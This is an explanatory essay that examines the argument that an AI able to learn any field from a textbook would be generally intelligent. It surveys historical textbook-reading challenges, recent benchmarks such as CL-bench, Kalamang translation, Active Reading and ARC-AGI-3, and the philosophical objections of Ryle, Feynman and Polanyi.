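# Does the ability to learn any field from a textbook imply general intelligence?

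## What the textbook-reading argument says

The textbook-reading argument holds that a machine would already be generally intelligent if it could read any textbook and then work competently in the field the book teaches, such as medicine or physics. The condition is about learning, so a program that engineers have filled with medical knowledge does not meet it, however good its diagnoses are.

Imagine that a hospital gives a standard cardiology textbook to a computer system with no background in the field. The system works through the book and then starts to see patients, including a sixty-year-old man who gets short of breath on the stairs. It has to find out how long this has been happening, order an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and perhaps an ultrasound scan, decide whether the problem is in the heart or the lungs, choose a drug, and notice three weeks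 later that the drug has not helped. Suppose it does all this about as well as an ordinary cardiologist. It then reads a textbook on solid-state physics and is soon doing useful work in a laboratory, and it does the same with soil science and one field after another. It would be odd to still call this system a cardiology program with added features, and the textbook-reading argument tries to explain why.

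### The argument in four steps

The version below is a reconstruction and does not reproduce any particular author's wording.

1. The supposition: a system can take any textbook, including one in a field new to it, and afterwards work competently in that field.
2. The breadth premise: no collection of field-specific methods could satisfy the supposition.
3. The definition premise: being able to become competent in any field in this way is what general intelligence means.
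4. The conclusion: the system is generally intelligent.

The breadth premise depends on a contrast with narrow systems, which are competent only at the tasks for which people built or trained them. Edward Feigenbaum's *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) describes an early plane-geometry program that outscored all of the thousands of high-school students who took the same standardised test, and a checkers program that beat one of the best players in the United States. In 1965 Feigenbaum began work on expert systems, programs that rival the best human specialists in one domain, such as a branch of medicine or the planning of a manufacturing process. By his count, people had built tens of thousands of them. He rated the performance of some as world-class but described them all as only "partially intelligent" because they lacked breadth. According to the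 breadth premise, no collection of such programs, with one for cardiology, one for solid-state physics and so on, would satisfy the supposition, since the next book may come from a field for which nobody has built a program.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is at the other end of the scale and means a machine with human-level competence across most cognitive tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual picture, in which humans are the standard example of general intelligence and a system that excels at only a few things ranks below them. Definitions of AGI differ and have changed over time. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to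 handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do sitting at a computer. Some cardiologists thread catheters into arteries, which the later definitions don't require of AGI, so a version of the cardiology case that includes this skill assumes more than AGI.

The definition premise says that general intelligence is the ability to learn any field from a textbook, so any system with that ability has general intelligence. Strictly, this conclusion doesn't depend on the breadth premise, which matters as a reason for accepting the definition. Suppose the breadth premise were false, and ten thousand separate programs, plus one more that picked the right program from the book's title, could together learn any field from a textbook. Few people would then want to define general intelligence as that ability. An objection to the breadth premise therefore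 still damages the argument.

The strict reading also defines general intelligence as the power to become competent in any field by reading. Human beings probably lack that power, since cardiologists, for example, also need years of supervised work on wards. The definition can't be right if humans are the standard example of general intelligence. One can fix this by letting "in this way" cover some teaching and practice alongside the book. Or one can drop the definition and claim only that the ability would be sufficient for general intelligence, which is all the conclusion needs.

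The conditional claim that a system would be generally intelligent if it could do what the supposition describes is separate from the factual claim that some system can do it. A sceptic about present machines can accept the conditional claim and add that nothing yet built comes close. Someone else can be impressed by machines that learn from manuals and papers and still doubt that this amounts to general intelligence. Experiments can settle whether a system learns a field from a book, but the conditional claim depends on what general intelligence is and on whether a system could perform as well without it.

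If the ability to learn any field from a textbook implies general intelligence, then any machine without general intelligence must fail to learn from some textbook. Anyone who accepts this implication but denies that today's systems are generally intelligent should expect that such a textbook can be found for them.

### What "any", "absorb" and "competent" mean

The argument is usually stated in terms of a machine that can *absorb* *any* textbook and become *competent*. Its plausibility depends heavily on what the three italicized words mean.

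If "any" means any field on a list that the builders have seen, the breadth premise is false, because with a large enough budget they can prepare for every item. If it means any field that has a textbook today, and the examiners conceal their choice until the day of the test, preparation is harder but perhaps not hopeless, since the number of such fields is finite and much of their literature is public. The breadth premise looks strongest on the most demanding reading, where "any" includes fields that did not exist when the builders finished their work, because the builders could not have prepared for those fields individually. Researchers can approximate this reading by testing a system on material written after its training or invented for the test.

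The word "absorb" needs explaining because current systems take in text in different ways. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pre-training, the first stage of building one, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text through many small adjustments to its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. After pre-training, it can also use information supplied with a request without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user pastes in a chapter on heart valves and asks about it, the model can draw on the chapter in its reply, but not in a new conversation where the chapter isn't included.

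A model might "absorb" a cardiology textbook in three senses. It may have seen the book, or many like it, in pre-training, in which case giving it the book changes little and its good answers come from what was already in its parameters. It may have the book in its context while it answers, which is real use of a new source but resembles an open-book exam. Or reading the book may change the model lastingly, as it does a student who can close the book and still know the subject a year later. Lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use is called continual learning. The supposition is that the field is new to the system, which rules out the first sense but leaves open whether the system can consult the book while answering.

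Being "competent" in cardiology could mean being able to pass an examination in it or being able to practise it, and the two are very different. Exam competence is the ability to answer set questions in a field correctly when the relevant facts are supplied. Practical competence is the ability to do a practitioner's work over time, which means gathering the facts, deciding, acting and correcting mistakes. An examination question about the breathless man would give his age, his symptoms and the result of his scan, and ask for the best drug. The question's writer has already done a good part of the cardiologist's job by deciding which facts matter. In the clinic, the man may forget to mention the tablets he takes for his back, the scan may be ambiguous, and the doctor must decide, without an answer key, when to stop looking.

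Fixed questions are another reason for caution about examinations. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that almost all AI benchmarks fix their questions in advance, so developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set measures only a small part of intelligence. It proposes a test of work in which a judge designs the task and does not reveal it to the system beforehand. Such a test comes much closer than a list of questions to practical competence and to the harder readings of "any".

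The argument has two premises: that a system can learn any field from a textbook, and that a system with this ability is generally intelligent. If pre-training already covered the field and the standard is an exam, the first premise is easy to establish. The second is then not very plausible, because a good memory for cardiology questions isn't what people mean by general intelligence. The second premise is more plausible if the field is new and the system must retain what it learns and apply it in practice, but the first then needs a great deal of evidence. The argument fails if it uses exam results in familiar fields to support the first premise while relying on the stricter standard to make the second plausible.

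### Earlier proposals for machines that learn from textbooks

AI researchers made textbook reading a goal of their field long before language models existed. Their proposals are more exact than the textbook-reading argument in one respect, because each had to specify what the machine would read and how to tell whether it had succeeded.

Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University set the pattern for the textbook challenge in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), which laid out long-range goals for the field. *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021) reviews what became of those goals. According to Mani, Reddy called for self-organising systems that would gain significant capabilities through perception, learning and discovery. One suggested task was to read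 a first-year physics textbook and answer questions on its chapters. Another was to assemble an appliance after watching a human mechanic do it. Later discussion mostly kept the textbook task, which requires only exam competence, rather than the appliance task, which requires something like practical competence learned by observation. When Feigenbaum repeated Reddy's challenge in 2003, he described it as reading a chapter and answering the questions at the back.

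Feigenbaum's own proposals grew out of his view that expert performance depends far more on knowledge than on elegant methods of inference. He wrote that he could see both the mathematics department and the medical school from his office at Stanford. The mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but in a medical emergency he would want his colleagues to take him to the doctors, who knew medicine and needed only fairly simple reasoning to use it. He concluded that the bottleneck in making a machine an expert was building a large knowledge base, a store of facts and concepts that a program can reason with. A machine that could fill its own knowledge base by reading would remove that bottleneck.

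Feigenbaum first proposed a test of expertise based on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by its behaviour. Feigenbaum's version uses three fields of science, engineering or medicine chosen in advance, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the judge and the human player are both members of the US National Academies. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify it in one of the three fields, and it need not have learned that field from a textbook.

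Feigenbaum's next challenge was to build software that learns a field from its textbooks. People would first encode a novice's understanding of one domain by hand, from a respected elementary text. The software would then read the next text in the field and add to the knowledge base. People could answer its questions and correct its misunderstandings, but their help could account for no more than ten per cent of the formal statements in the knowledge base. Feigenbaum proposed to measure progress against stages of human education, such as the end of a college major, a master's degree and a doctorate, with the expert test last. After that, the machine would keep up with new literature and retake the expert test every two years.

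Passing Feigenbaum's expert test would have shown less than the textbook-reading argument claims. He designed it to examine the depth and complexity of reasoning, separately from breadth, which he took to be what Turing's original test examines. A machine that became an expert in molecular biology by reading would have passed even if it knew nothing about cardiology or contract law. Feigenbaum's view of expertise also suggests an objection to the argument. If a specialist's performance consists mostly of knowledge plus simple reasoning, a machine with a good reading procedure might become a specialist without being especially good at thinking. His proposal, which has a hand-built start in a single domain, does not address whether one reading procedure that worked for *every* field would still count as narrow.

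The closest match in print to the supposition appeared two years later in *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science* (2005), a collection of proposals that MITRE, a non-profit research company, prepared for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One proposal, the Scholastic Grand Challenge, called for an autonomous system that could read and understand a textbook on any subject, provided the book was at a suitable level. A system might have to study beginners' science before college chemistry, for example. The organisers would not tell entrants the subject. Each system would study one chapter in a fixed time, ask a human teacher questions in a virtual classroom shared by all entrants, and then take a test that could also cover earlier chapters. A system that scored below the threshold could not go on to the next chapter.

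MITRE set three milestones. In the first year, systems would read a primer written for them, "A Young Computer's First Reader". By the fifth year, the winner would score at least 65% in a course for ten-year-olds. By the tenth year, it would read a college textbook and reach 85% of human performance on a standardised test. MITRE meant good answers to demonstrate understanding of the book, but did not claim that they would demonstrate general intelligence.

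Its rules show how hard it is to make a field "new". Systems were to have no prior knowledge of the course's subject and no network connection once the course began, so they had to internalise the material rather than search the web for matching answers. But before the course, while the subject was still secret, they could download anything. This mattered little in 2005, when a program could not do much with a mass of raw text. With a language model, it would defeat the rule against prior knowledge, because a model pre-trained on much of the web already has a good deal of the course in its parameters.

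A proposal in the same collection, for a machine that writes reports on request, ranks poor reports on every subject above excellent reports on a few, because fifty years of AI engineering had given little hope of getting from excellence in a few subjects to coverage of all of them. This gives some support to the breadth premise, but failure up to 2005 falls well short of showing that no collection of specialised methods could ever succeed.

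### What the first textbook systems achieved

The early attempts mostly avoided reading. Mani notes that people encoded both the textbook's knowledge and the questions by hand, so the programs did not have to process natural language. Project Halo, which Paul Allen's company Vulcan financed in the early 2000s, took this approach. Teams of engineers translated part of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. Their programs could then reason over that content, which they had not learned by reading, to answer questions in the style of an Advanced Placement exam, an American test of college-level work for high school students.

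*Inquire Biology* (Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) describes an electronic textbook that used a similar store of knowledge to answer students' typed questions, for example about the structure of something or how two things compare. In an initial controlled experiment, community college students who used it outperformed students with the printed book or an ordinary electronic edition. The experiment measured the students' learning, so it provides little evidence about whether a machine can learn biology from a book.

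Aristo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, worked from ordinary text. Its target was New York State's science exam for eighth-graders, who are about fourteen. Reddy (2019), in *Grand Challenges of AI*, breaks the improvement down by method. Retrieval methods, which look for passages or word associations linking a question to a possible answer, scored 58.1%. Adding reasoning methods raised the score to 72.2%, and adding large language models raised it to 90.7%, on a hidden set of 119 questions from five years of exams.

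One of Reddy's examples shows that some of those marks required little understanding. The question is what may cause infections, and the correct choice is microorganisms. Aristo's text collection contained a sentence saying that products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection. The words "microorganisms" and "infection" also appeared together in many other sentences, so a program that only counts such pairings would get the mark.

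Reddy and Mani drew different conclusions from this result. Reddy declared that Aristo had met the challenge of understanding science textbooks by taking an examination. Two years later, Mani saw only "moderate amounts of progress" toward the wider goal and pointed out that the score covered multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Mani's verdict fits the 1988 proposal better. Reddy had asked for a machine that reads a particular first-year physics book and answers questions on it, whereas Aristo answered school questions using a large body of text and what its language models had learned in training. MITRE's timetable, counted from 2005, would have put the college-level milestone in 2015, four years before Aristo succeeded at eighth-grade science.

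Language models have since passed school, college and professional exams in many subjects, including medicine. Their exam performance goes well beyond what Reddy and MITRE asked for. But the models had generally been pre-trained on text covering the same subjects, so the scores do not measure how much a model could have learned from the textbook alone.

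## Learning from a book the system has not seen

If a language model pre-trained on thousands of medical texts answers cardiology questions well, that doesn't show it can learn a field from a textbook, because cardiology was not new to it. A proper test of learning from a book compares the same system's performance with and without the book, on material where it does badly without it.

Material a model has not seen is hard to find. Its training data may contain the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination, which lets the model score well by remembering answers. Writing new questions removes that problem, but the model may still know the field from other books, lecture notes and websites. Researchers have dealt with this by inventing a subject, or by choosing one so obscure that hardly anyone has written about it.

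### Three ways for a text to enter a model

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters using a vast number of texts, of which any one book is a small part. What the model learns this way lasts, but it is uneven. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, point out that models struggle with facts that appear rarely in the training data. Pre-training is also a poor match for the supposition, because developers do it once, before anyone knows which book the system will have to read.

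In-context learning gives the model the exact wording of the text and needs no training, but what the model learns is temporary. The Chinese company Tencent, which studies this kind of learning, says in DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Çinli teknoloji devinden çapıcı yapay zeka tespiti* that the model forgets what it learned when its context window (the text it can take in at one time) closes.

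Finally, developers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. The new knowledge is then available in every later conversation, but fine-tuning can also wipe out older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that it can make models produce more fabricated statements, or leave them able to repeat a new fact but not to reason with it.

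### CL-bench: new knowledge in the context

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench, the most direct test so far of learning from text supplied with a request. It contains 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. In one context, the model has to learn the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents and principles, and then decide cases under it. In others, it has to give troubleshooting steps from an unfamiliar product manual, or work out a physical law from measurements of electrons spiralling in a magnetic field. About half of the tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

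To avoid contamination, experts invented some of the material and altered some existing material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. They took the rest from new or very specialised sources that training data was unlikely to cover well. Altered material is demanding because the model has to follow the text even where it contradicts its training data. As a check, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, the best performer on the benchmark, 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them.

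That check shows that the tasks require the context, but not that the field is new to the model. A model judging a case in an invented country can still use what it learned earlier about precedents and how lawyers argue from them. Dou and colleagues accept this, and describe context learning as combining new knowledge with reasoning abilities the model already has. The model is like a lawyer who moves to another jurisdiction, whereas the supposition also covers someone who has never studied law.

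Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met all of them. GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Its verdicts matched those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 verdicts also put its accuracy above 90%.

GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the ten models tested averaged 17.2%. Results varied a lot with the kind of material. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying legal and regulatory rules, where the text reads like a reference manual and the model has to find and apply the right provision. Models did much worse on legal advice, which requires judgment about a messy situation. They also did much worse on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%.

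It's hard to say how bad a score of 23.7% is. *ContextGuard* (2026), which proposes a way for models to check their own answers, notes that a model can follow the main line of reasoning correctly and still fail over a few scattered requirements. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about a quarter of tasks with 16 or 17 criteria. Real errors probably cluster in particular tasks, so GPT-5.1 probably meets fewer than 92% of the criteria, but its rate may still be far above 23.7%.

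Most of the criteria do not seem arbitrary. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements to the task or its context, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not have derived. A bigger problem is that there is no human baseline. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material could not serve as unbiased subjects, while other people might lack the background to follow it. Without a baseline, nobody knows whether a capable graduate given the same text and strict marking would score 40% or 90%.

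Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misused something in it and 35.3% broke formatting instructions, with many failing in more than one way. Weaker models ignored the context more often, up to about 66% of the time. Every model misused the context at least 60% of the time, so the better models seem to have improved more at noticing what is in the text than at applying it.

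In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the documentation for a drone system. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone should fly or where, all of which the job required.

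Models did worse with longer contexts. Most solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000, although GPT-5.1 solved 16.2% of the latter. The longest inputs in CL-bench are 65,000 tokens, while a large university textbook can be several hundred thousand. CL-bench therefore measures learning from something more like a chapter or a manual, and the trend gives no reason to expect better results from a whole book.

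Later models had not done much better by July 2026, when 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reported 24.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for Tencent's Hy3. The figures come from Tencent, which has an interest in both the benchmark and Hy3. The increase of about one point over GPT-5.1 is also too small to mean much, since a separate run in *From Context to Skills* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 21.1%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that twelve existing methods for changing how models handle the text brought limited gains over simply giving the model the full context.

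Textbook authors select and order their material for the reader, and CL-bench contexts are similarly well organised. A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday records instead. One task is to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. Hy3 scored 17.0% on this test in Tencent's July figures, and models again score close to zero without the context. Further attempts soon stop adding newly solved tasks, and the share of tasks that a model solves on every attempt drops steeply as attempts increase. A cardiologist who read the same records correctly only on some days would not be competent, so this inconsistency is a problem for practical use.

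### Learning a language from one grammar book

Researchers can test whether a system learns from a real book by choosing a subject that is nearly absent from the web, such as an obscure language. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) uses Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers. The language models received several hundred pages of reference material written by field linguists, including a grammar, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. They then had to translate new sentences to and from Kalamang.

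Unlike CL-bench, this experiment compared the models with a human, though only one, who learned Kalamang from the same materials. The scores use chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation. From Kalamang into English, the best model scored 44.7 and the human 51.6. From English into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 and the human 57.0. A year later, *Gemini 1.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2024) reported that a model with room for the whole book in its context translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same content.

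The Gemini result appears very close to what the supposition describes, at least for one narrow skill. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated a grammar book's explanations of how the language works from its translated example sentences, and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data. Fine-tuning a small conventional translation system also gave results comparable to those of a language model with the grammar book.

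A textbook differs from a dataset mostly in its explanations. If the explanations contribute almost nothing, the model has learned from a small set of translated sentences that happened to be in a book. An ordinary translation program, which is clearly a narrow system, can do that too.

The finding has limits, because people also learn a great deal from worked examples, and a score based on matching characters may barely reflect the fine points that a grammar explains. Aycock and colleagues found grammatical information more useful for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and for labelling the parts of words with their meanings and functions. CL-bench also suggests that models can learn from explanations, since many of its tasks require a model to apply rules that the text states outright, and models solve some of them. It seems that current models can use explanations, but less reliably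 than examples, and that a good score after reading a book doesn't show which of the two the model used.

### Agents that read game manuals

Researchers combined reading with action well before large language models. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, built a program that played the strategy game Civilization II using the official manual. The program chose its moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game. As it played, it learned which sentences of the manual were relevant to the current situation and how they should affect its choices. It learned this only from how the games went, without anyone labelling the sentences. It won over 78% of its games against the built-in computer opponent, 27 percentage points more than a version that did not use the manual.

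Wu and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to Atari games in *Read and Reap the Rewards*. A language component extracted advice from a game's instruction manual, and the player received an extra reward during training when it followed that advice. Several standard learning algorithms improved faster as a result.

These systems acted on what they read, which goes beyond answering questions about a text. However, the manual supplemented practice, since the programs still had to play many games. Their designers had also built them around a particular kind of game and decided in advance how text could influence play. A program like this that reads the Civilization manual is still narrow, so using a manual successfully is not by itself a sign of generality.

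### Storing a text in the parameters

Lin and colleagues at Meta developed Active Reading, a method that tests whether a model can retain what it reads. The model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline, explaining a concept by analogy or setting itself questions. It then carries out each proposal, producing a large amount of new text about the document. The researchers train the model on this text, then ask it questions without giving it the document.

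The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, and about four billion words of generated text for each study method. One set of questions was about obscure facts from Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, was about the financial reports of public companies. Some FinanceBench questions only required finding a fact, while others required calculation or reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

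| What the model was given | Wikipedia facts | FinanceBench, finding facts | FinanceBench, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Repeated training on the original documents | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Active Reading, general version | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| No extra training, but the documents in its context | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Active Reading was clearly a much better way to store facts than repeated training on the same pages. But the experiment mainly measured recall, and the paper states that its focus is knowledge rather than reasoning. On the fact-finding questions in FinanceBench, the trained model reached 78% of the untrained model's score with access to the documents. On the full set, it reached only 60%. This suggests that when questions require some use of the facts, the model does considerably better with the documents available.

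The Wikipedia part of the experiment also falls short of the supposition because it doesn't involve a new field. The base model had already been trained on Wikipedia, so Active Reading helped it remember facts it had seen but mostly failed to retain.

A system that could learn any field from a textbook would have to read one book after another, but Lin and colleagues had trouble when they added more material. With four times and then sixteen times as many other Wikipedia documents in the training material, the model's recall of the original facts fell substantially. They recovered it by changing the model's parameters in larger steps and mixing in a lot of ordinary pre-training text, which made the procedure much more like pre-training. They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia and trained a model on eight trillion tokens. It answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test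 of obscure facts, compared with 7.3% for the base model. This nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, a model more than eighty times its size, but it took an industrial training run, which is very different from reading a book.

### Do fixed skills count as general intelligence?

The CL-bench and Active Reading results matter more if a generally intelligent system has to keep learning after release. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it does, and that it must be able to learn quickly from small amounts of data.

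Its main example is AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. The post generously assumes that a human professional has practised for 23 years, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. It adds that strategies in StarCraft II keep changing. According to some top players, AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar could not learn from them. The post acknowledges that the evidence for this is anecdotal.

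The figure of 2,500 is less relevant to the textbook-reading argument than it looks, because AlphaStar had little to build on except recorded games, whereas a human player brings years of other experience. The argument is about adding a field to a system that already knows a lot. For a pre-trained model, a fairer measure is how much *additional* material it needs, which can be a few thousand tokens in CL-bench. The model uses those tokens poorly, but a shortage of data isn't the problem.

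The post's point about change is harder to answer. A cardiologist who learned from a textbook in 2016 and never updated would by now be giving some patients outdated treatment. Cardiologists also learn things about their own hospitals and their own mistakes that no textbook contains. On this view, a model with fixed parameters may pass any test set today and still lack the ability to keep learning that made people call cardiologists intelligent.

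One reply is that a system can improve with fixed parameters by keeping its experience in a long context or in notes. Dou and colleagues defend part of this view, arguing that supplying a field's knowledge in the context immediately makes a model a specialist, without the expense of retraining or the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* provides some experimental support. It tests systems on 301 tasks in six sequences and rewards those that build on earlier experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranked first among the twelve systems the company evaluated, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, a more elaborate system for programming, earned 0.185. The difference is small, but it at least suggests that a simple record of past experience is currently hard to beat.

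A long context probably works well enough for one patient. If the man with breathlessness returns after three weeks, a model with his full record can detect that the drug hasn't helped. A long context works less well for ten years of patients, since CL-bench scores fall as contexts get longer. Notes shorten the text, and *From Context to Skills* reports gains from turning a context into reusable skills, especially for carrying out procedures and finding patterns in data. But someone or something has to decide what to write down before it's clear what will matter. Some of what a practitioner learns may also be impossible to write down.

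Retraining is the other substitute. A developer could collect a system's experience each month and train the next version on it, so that the product improves even though no single version does. Whether this counts depends on how much work people have to do for each field. If engineers had to design one training method for cardiology and another for soil science, the result would look like the collection of field-specific methods that the breadth premise is meant to rule out. Active Reading requires fairly little work of this kind. The general version in the table used no information about the test questions. A version that used information about the kind of test did slightly better on Wikipedia facts and slightly worse on FinanceBench.

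The forum post's author anticipated some of this in a comment, granting for the sake of discussion that AI systems could learn continually but arguing that they would still learn too slowly and generalise too poorly to be competent in most occupations. Elsewhere in the comments, the author called language models just another kind of narrow AI, like AlphaStar. A commenter replied that the same learning techniques had worked for language, images, board games and proteins, so the techniques might be more general than any system built with them. Today's models do have fixed parameters, and the two sides disagree more about how much new material a system may need before its learning stops counting as intelligent. The evidence from Active Reading favours the sceptic on that point, because the method took billions of words of generated text to store the facts from roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles.

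### ARC-AGI-3: learning without a manual

A textbook gives the reader rules that other people have already discovered. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its own actions. People can solve all of the environments.

The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. The best score in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April, was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model that differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for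 every provider and which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

The September scores, even on the Standard harness, make it much harder to argue than it was in the spring that models can learn only from what people have written for them. Some of the gain may come from developers training their models on similar games, since the format of the test is public even though the environments used for scoring are not. The scores are also little evidence of how well a system learns from reading, because it could be good at exploring a small artificial world and still misapply what it reads in a manual. The July figures for CL-bench predate both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the two abilities have improved together.

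The model was the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point improvement came from the software around it, including how that software managed the record of what had happened so far. In the dispute over continual learning, this supports the view that good record-keeping can make up for fixed parameters, at least within a game. A game is much shorter than a year in a clinic, and its rules stay the same throughout.

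## What textbooks leave out of professional skill

A system could memorize every sentence of a cardiology textbook and still treat a breathless patient badly. Philosophers have given two reasons to expect this. First, knowing all the facts and rules of a job may not be the same as being able to do it. Second, skilled people may know things that nobody can put into words, and that textbooks therefore can't contain.

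### Ryle on knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguishes knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true, and argues that no amount of factual knowledge is enough to make a skill. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see how it applies.

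Ryle's regress argument, set out most fully in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), rules out the idea that the weak player lacks only one more piece of information, about when to use each maxim. Ryle was arguing against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule, and does so intelligently.
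2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick the relevant rule from thousands and see how it fits the case.
3. By step 1, they can do this intelligently only if they first consider a further rule, about which rule to consider.
4. The same is true of the further rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then begin to act intelligently. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

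A cardiology textbook may state that breathlessness when lying flat suggests heart failure. But when a patient mentions only getting breathless on the stairs, the doctor has to realise that he should ask about lying flat. A rule about when to ask would help only a doctor who could tell when that rule applied. At some point the doctor has to be good at using what he knows without a further rule.

Ryle wrote that a good surgeon must know medical science but must also have learned many things by practice. He thought rules mostly help people who are still learning.

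The regress is a problem for the view that an expert is a store of statements. Feigenbaum's picture of expertise, a large knowledge base with fairly simple reasoning on top, is close to that view. An expert system escapes the regress because its reasoning program runs without looking up instructions for running. But the program has to be good at selecting and applying facts, and adding more facts won't make it good at this. Language models have the same difficulty. Their most common errors on CL-bench were ignoring something in the text and misusing it, which closely resemble the weak chess player's two failings.

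Ryle's argument is compatible with machines knowing how to do things. He judges skill by performance across varied conditions. To find out whether a soldier's bull's eye was luck, we watch the soldier shoot again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. A machine could pass a test like that. Ryle also held that in intelligent practice, unlike habit, each performance changes the ones that follow, because the person is still learning. A model that treats its thousandth patient exactly as it treated its first would not meet that condition, which gives some support to the sceptics about fixed parameters.

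### Feynman's students in Brazil

The physicist Richard Feynman taught students somewhat like Ryle's weak chess player in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* he recalls that they could state that light reflected from a medium with a refractive index (a measure of how much a material bends light) is polarised, but could not give an example when he asked for one. He told them to look through a polarising filter at the light coming off the bay outside, and they were astonished to find it polarised. They had learned the sentence without realising that water was such a medium.

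These students had exam competence. They could repeat the laws and solve problems of the kind their teachers had set, but they couldn't connect the words to the sea outside the window. In his address, Ryle calls this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". His example is a man who can recite the distances from Oxford to various towns but can't use them to work out how far apart two places on the same road are.

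People often cite the Brazilian students as a warning about language models, which have read far more physics than anyone but have never handled the things it describes. Researchers now test models directly for the students' failing. The story is weaker evidence against textbooks in general, though. Feynman also complained about a book that defined triboluminescence as the light crystals emit when crushed. He suggested that it instead tell readers to crush a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark and look for a bluish flash. A textbook can include that instruction, and a reader who follows it will learn what the definition failed to teach. Much of what the students lacked could have been in print, but they also needed a reason to try things out, which their examinations didn't give them.

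### Polanyi and Dreyfus on what experts can't say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that some knowledge, which he called tacit, cannot be written down. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Physicists can write down the formula for this curve, but few cyclists know it, and knowing it doesn't enable anyone to ride.

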